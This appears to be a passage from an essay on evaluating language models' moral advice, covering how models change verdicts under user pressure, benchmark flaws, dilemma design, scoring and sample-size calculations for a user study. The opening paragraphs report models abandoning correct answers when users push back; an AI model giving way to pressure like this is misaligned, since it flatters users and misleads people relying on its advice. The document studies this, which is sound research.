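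At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. None of those replays gave it a good reason to change, so they can't show whether it would respond to one. Huang and Zhang tested models on arithmetic, where the right answer is known, so they could tell good changes from bad ones. When a user's opinion put pressure on its answer, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the sum and abandoned wrong answers far more than right ones, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more.

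Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to make the same distinction for moral questions. They told nine older models that experts or most people favoured an answer, without saying why. Models that had started out wrong switched 36.8% of the time when pushed towards the answer that a benchmark marked correct, and models that had started out right switched 37.1% of the time when pushed away from it. On factual questions the rates were 40.2% and 31.8%, so the models were somewhat better there at telling good pressure from bad.

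Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models change their moral judgments under pressure regardless of whether it pushes them towards the right answer or away from it, but this result may come from a flaw in the benchmark. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time on a two-way choice, about the same as guessing. If the marked answers had so little to do with the models' own judgments, the models would not respond differently to pressure towards those answers and pressure away from them. The remedies they tried are still informative. Asking for brief reasoning made the models switch more in both directions, and telling them to judge independently of others' views made them switch less in both. A developer who gave the care-home chatbot the second instruction would see fewer changed answers under a bare challenge and might think the problem solved,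 unless the test also included challenges that gave good reasons to change.

### Dilemmas, reasons and scoring

Most published dilemmas are too tidy for this test. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models and found that nearly all used cases in which someone had already picked out the details that matter. Only three papers tested whether a model knows when it needs more information. A real carer might mention the cost of a stairlift, an argument with a brother and the mother's age before getting to the nights. The test should use messages like that and accept "Could anyone stay with her at night?" as a good first answer.

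Test results may change when the cases are untidy. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had members of the public compare moral analyses by six models and by other people. On standard dilemmas, the models did as well as the human writers or better. On new stories that buried the relevant details among irrelevant ones, three of the six did worse than ordinary people at spotting what mattered. Those models are old, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Irrelevant material changed how many features the eight models it tested listed, but had less effect on the moral content of the lists.

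The good reasons need a control too. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of morally relevant considerations. One way to test for competence is to change a detail and see whether the verdict changes only when it should. UAB Reporter (2026) gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which may be excusable if the lie is about a surprise party, whatever the day of the week. In the care-home case, the developer could replace "she knew about the nights" with "she asked me on a Tuesday". If that changed 30% of the verdicts, most of the 46% would have come from adding a fact of any kind.

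Real contradictions are fairly easy to find. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed 24.3% of their verdicts when a story was retold from another point of view or without the forum's usual phrases, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. A developer could also check for circular rankings with a transitivity test like the one in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). A model that ranks honesty above loyalty, loyalty above safety, and safety above honesty can't be applying one consistent order.

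The model should answer in ordinary prose, because that is what users read and because Huang and Zhang found that pressure pushes yes/no answers towards "no". But prose is harder to score. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people sorted 100 free replies into five verdicts and agreed on 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator. Scorers who don't know what the user said could sort replies by whether the promise was kept, softened, withdrawn or reversed. Softening matters most here because users are least likely to notice it.

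### A test on users

A model could pass all of this and still leave people no better at judging its advice. To test for that, a developer could ask people to read the care-home case and rate the move from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible). Participants would then read a chatbot's verdict and reasons, and rate the move again. Each would send the same challenge, "Why should I trust a machine's ethics?", and read one of four replies: a repeat of the reasons, an account of how the chatbot was trained, a statement of uncertainty, or an offer to leave the judgment to them. They would then rate the move a third time and say how much they trust the chatbot.

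Half the people reading each reply would have received sound advice and half unsound advice, which makes eight groups. Within each group, half would read advice for the move and half against it, so that soundness isn't linked to one verdict. Everything else should stay the same, as in the experiments by Landes and colleagues. This includes length, because *A moral Turing test* found that the length of a justification, and even its typos, affected whether people agreed with it.

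The number of people depends on how small an effect the developer wants to be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251 people.

If ratings typically vary by 24 points, groups of 250 people would be large enough to detect a difference of 6 points. Eight groups of that size require 2,000 people. Using each person's first rating to help predict their last would reduce this number. If the two ratings correlate at 0.6, the first explains 36% of the variation in the last, so each group would need only about 160 people.

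The most useful comparison is of how well each reply helps people tell good advice from bad, and it needs more people. Suppose that after one reply people end up 12 points closer to sound advice and 9 points closer to unsound advice, while after another they end up 9 and 3 points closer. The first reply is more persuasive, but the second is more helpful by this measure, with a gap of 6 points instead of 3. Comparing those gaps involves four groups, each with its own random error, so detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between the gaps takes about 500 people per group. With 250 per group, researchers could easily find that a reply raises or lowers influence but miss whether it improves anyone's judgment.

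Trust ratings are easy to add, and they could show when a reply makes people trust the chatbot more without making them better at judging its advice. But they can't replace the other measures, because a developer who chose the reply with the highest trust score might well choose the defensive one if users found it impressive.

### Fixing "sound" without an answer key

"Sound" has to describe the reasoning rather than the verdict. The easiest way to make advice unsound is to add a checkable mistake, such as ignoring a night carer who is available and affordable in the story, but the mistake has to be plausible.

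*MoReBench* (2025) offers a method for the moral part of the argument. Its researchers had 53 experts in moral philosophy write checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, with a total of 23,018 points that good reasoning should include or avoid, each weighted by importance. To check whether the checklists favoured one verdict, experts wrote poor, middling and good reasoning for a randomly chosen conclusion in 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The checklist scores distinguished the three levels of quality, but the two sets of good reasoning had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest slant, but a developer could produce sound and unsound advice for both verdicts in the same way.

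The checklists also have faults. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of them broke the benchmark's own rule about how general each point should be, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Models asked to write checklists themselves covered 81% to 89% of what the experts had listed, far more than when they simply answered. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify more of what matters in a dilemma than they put in one answer. That seems right, though Mistral 7B, a small and old model, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests the measure is rather lenient. Because the checklists can be faulty, a second group of experts should check the list used in the user test before anyone calls advice unsound for leaving something out.

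Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging a moral adviser as people judge one another, by whether it is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. The first two criteria can be applied to a single piece of advice. Asking the public to rate the advice's soundness would be simpler, but the ratings may measure only how convincing it is, and the test needs to keep soundness and convincingness separate. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, raters scored professional philosophers' analyses no higher than other people's, either because the philosophers' analyses were no better or because the raters couldn't tell that they were.

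### Long use and real stakes

Volunteers reading about someone else's mother have no promise of their own to keep, and they send a challenge only because the researchers told them to. Letting them write their own challenges would help with the second problem but would make the groups harder to compare.

One conversation also can't show what happens to someone who consults a chatbot every day for a year. A reply that invites the user to check the reasons might build a useful habit, or the user might stop reading it after seeing it a few times. Researchers would have to follow people for months and occasionally give them a new dilemma to think through without the chatbot, to see whether their reasoning had improved or worsened.

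Language models are a poor substitute for people in the role of users, though they would be quicker and cheaper. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, and the models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well. Simulated users can help find badly written replies before the experiment starts, but they can't be used to measure how much a reply sways people.

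Real stakes are the hardest thing to include in a test. Researchers could recruit people who are deciding about a parent's care, but they couldn't ethically give half of them unsound advice. They could instead give everyone sound advice, vary the reply that follows it, and ask some weeks later what each person decided and whether they could still explain why. That would show which reply helps people who got good advice, but not which one protects people who got bad advice.
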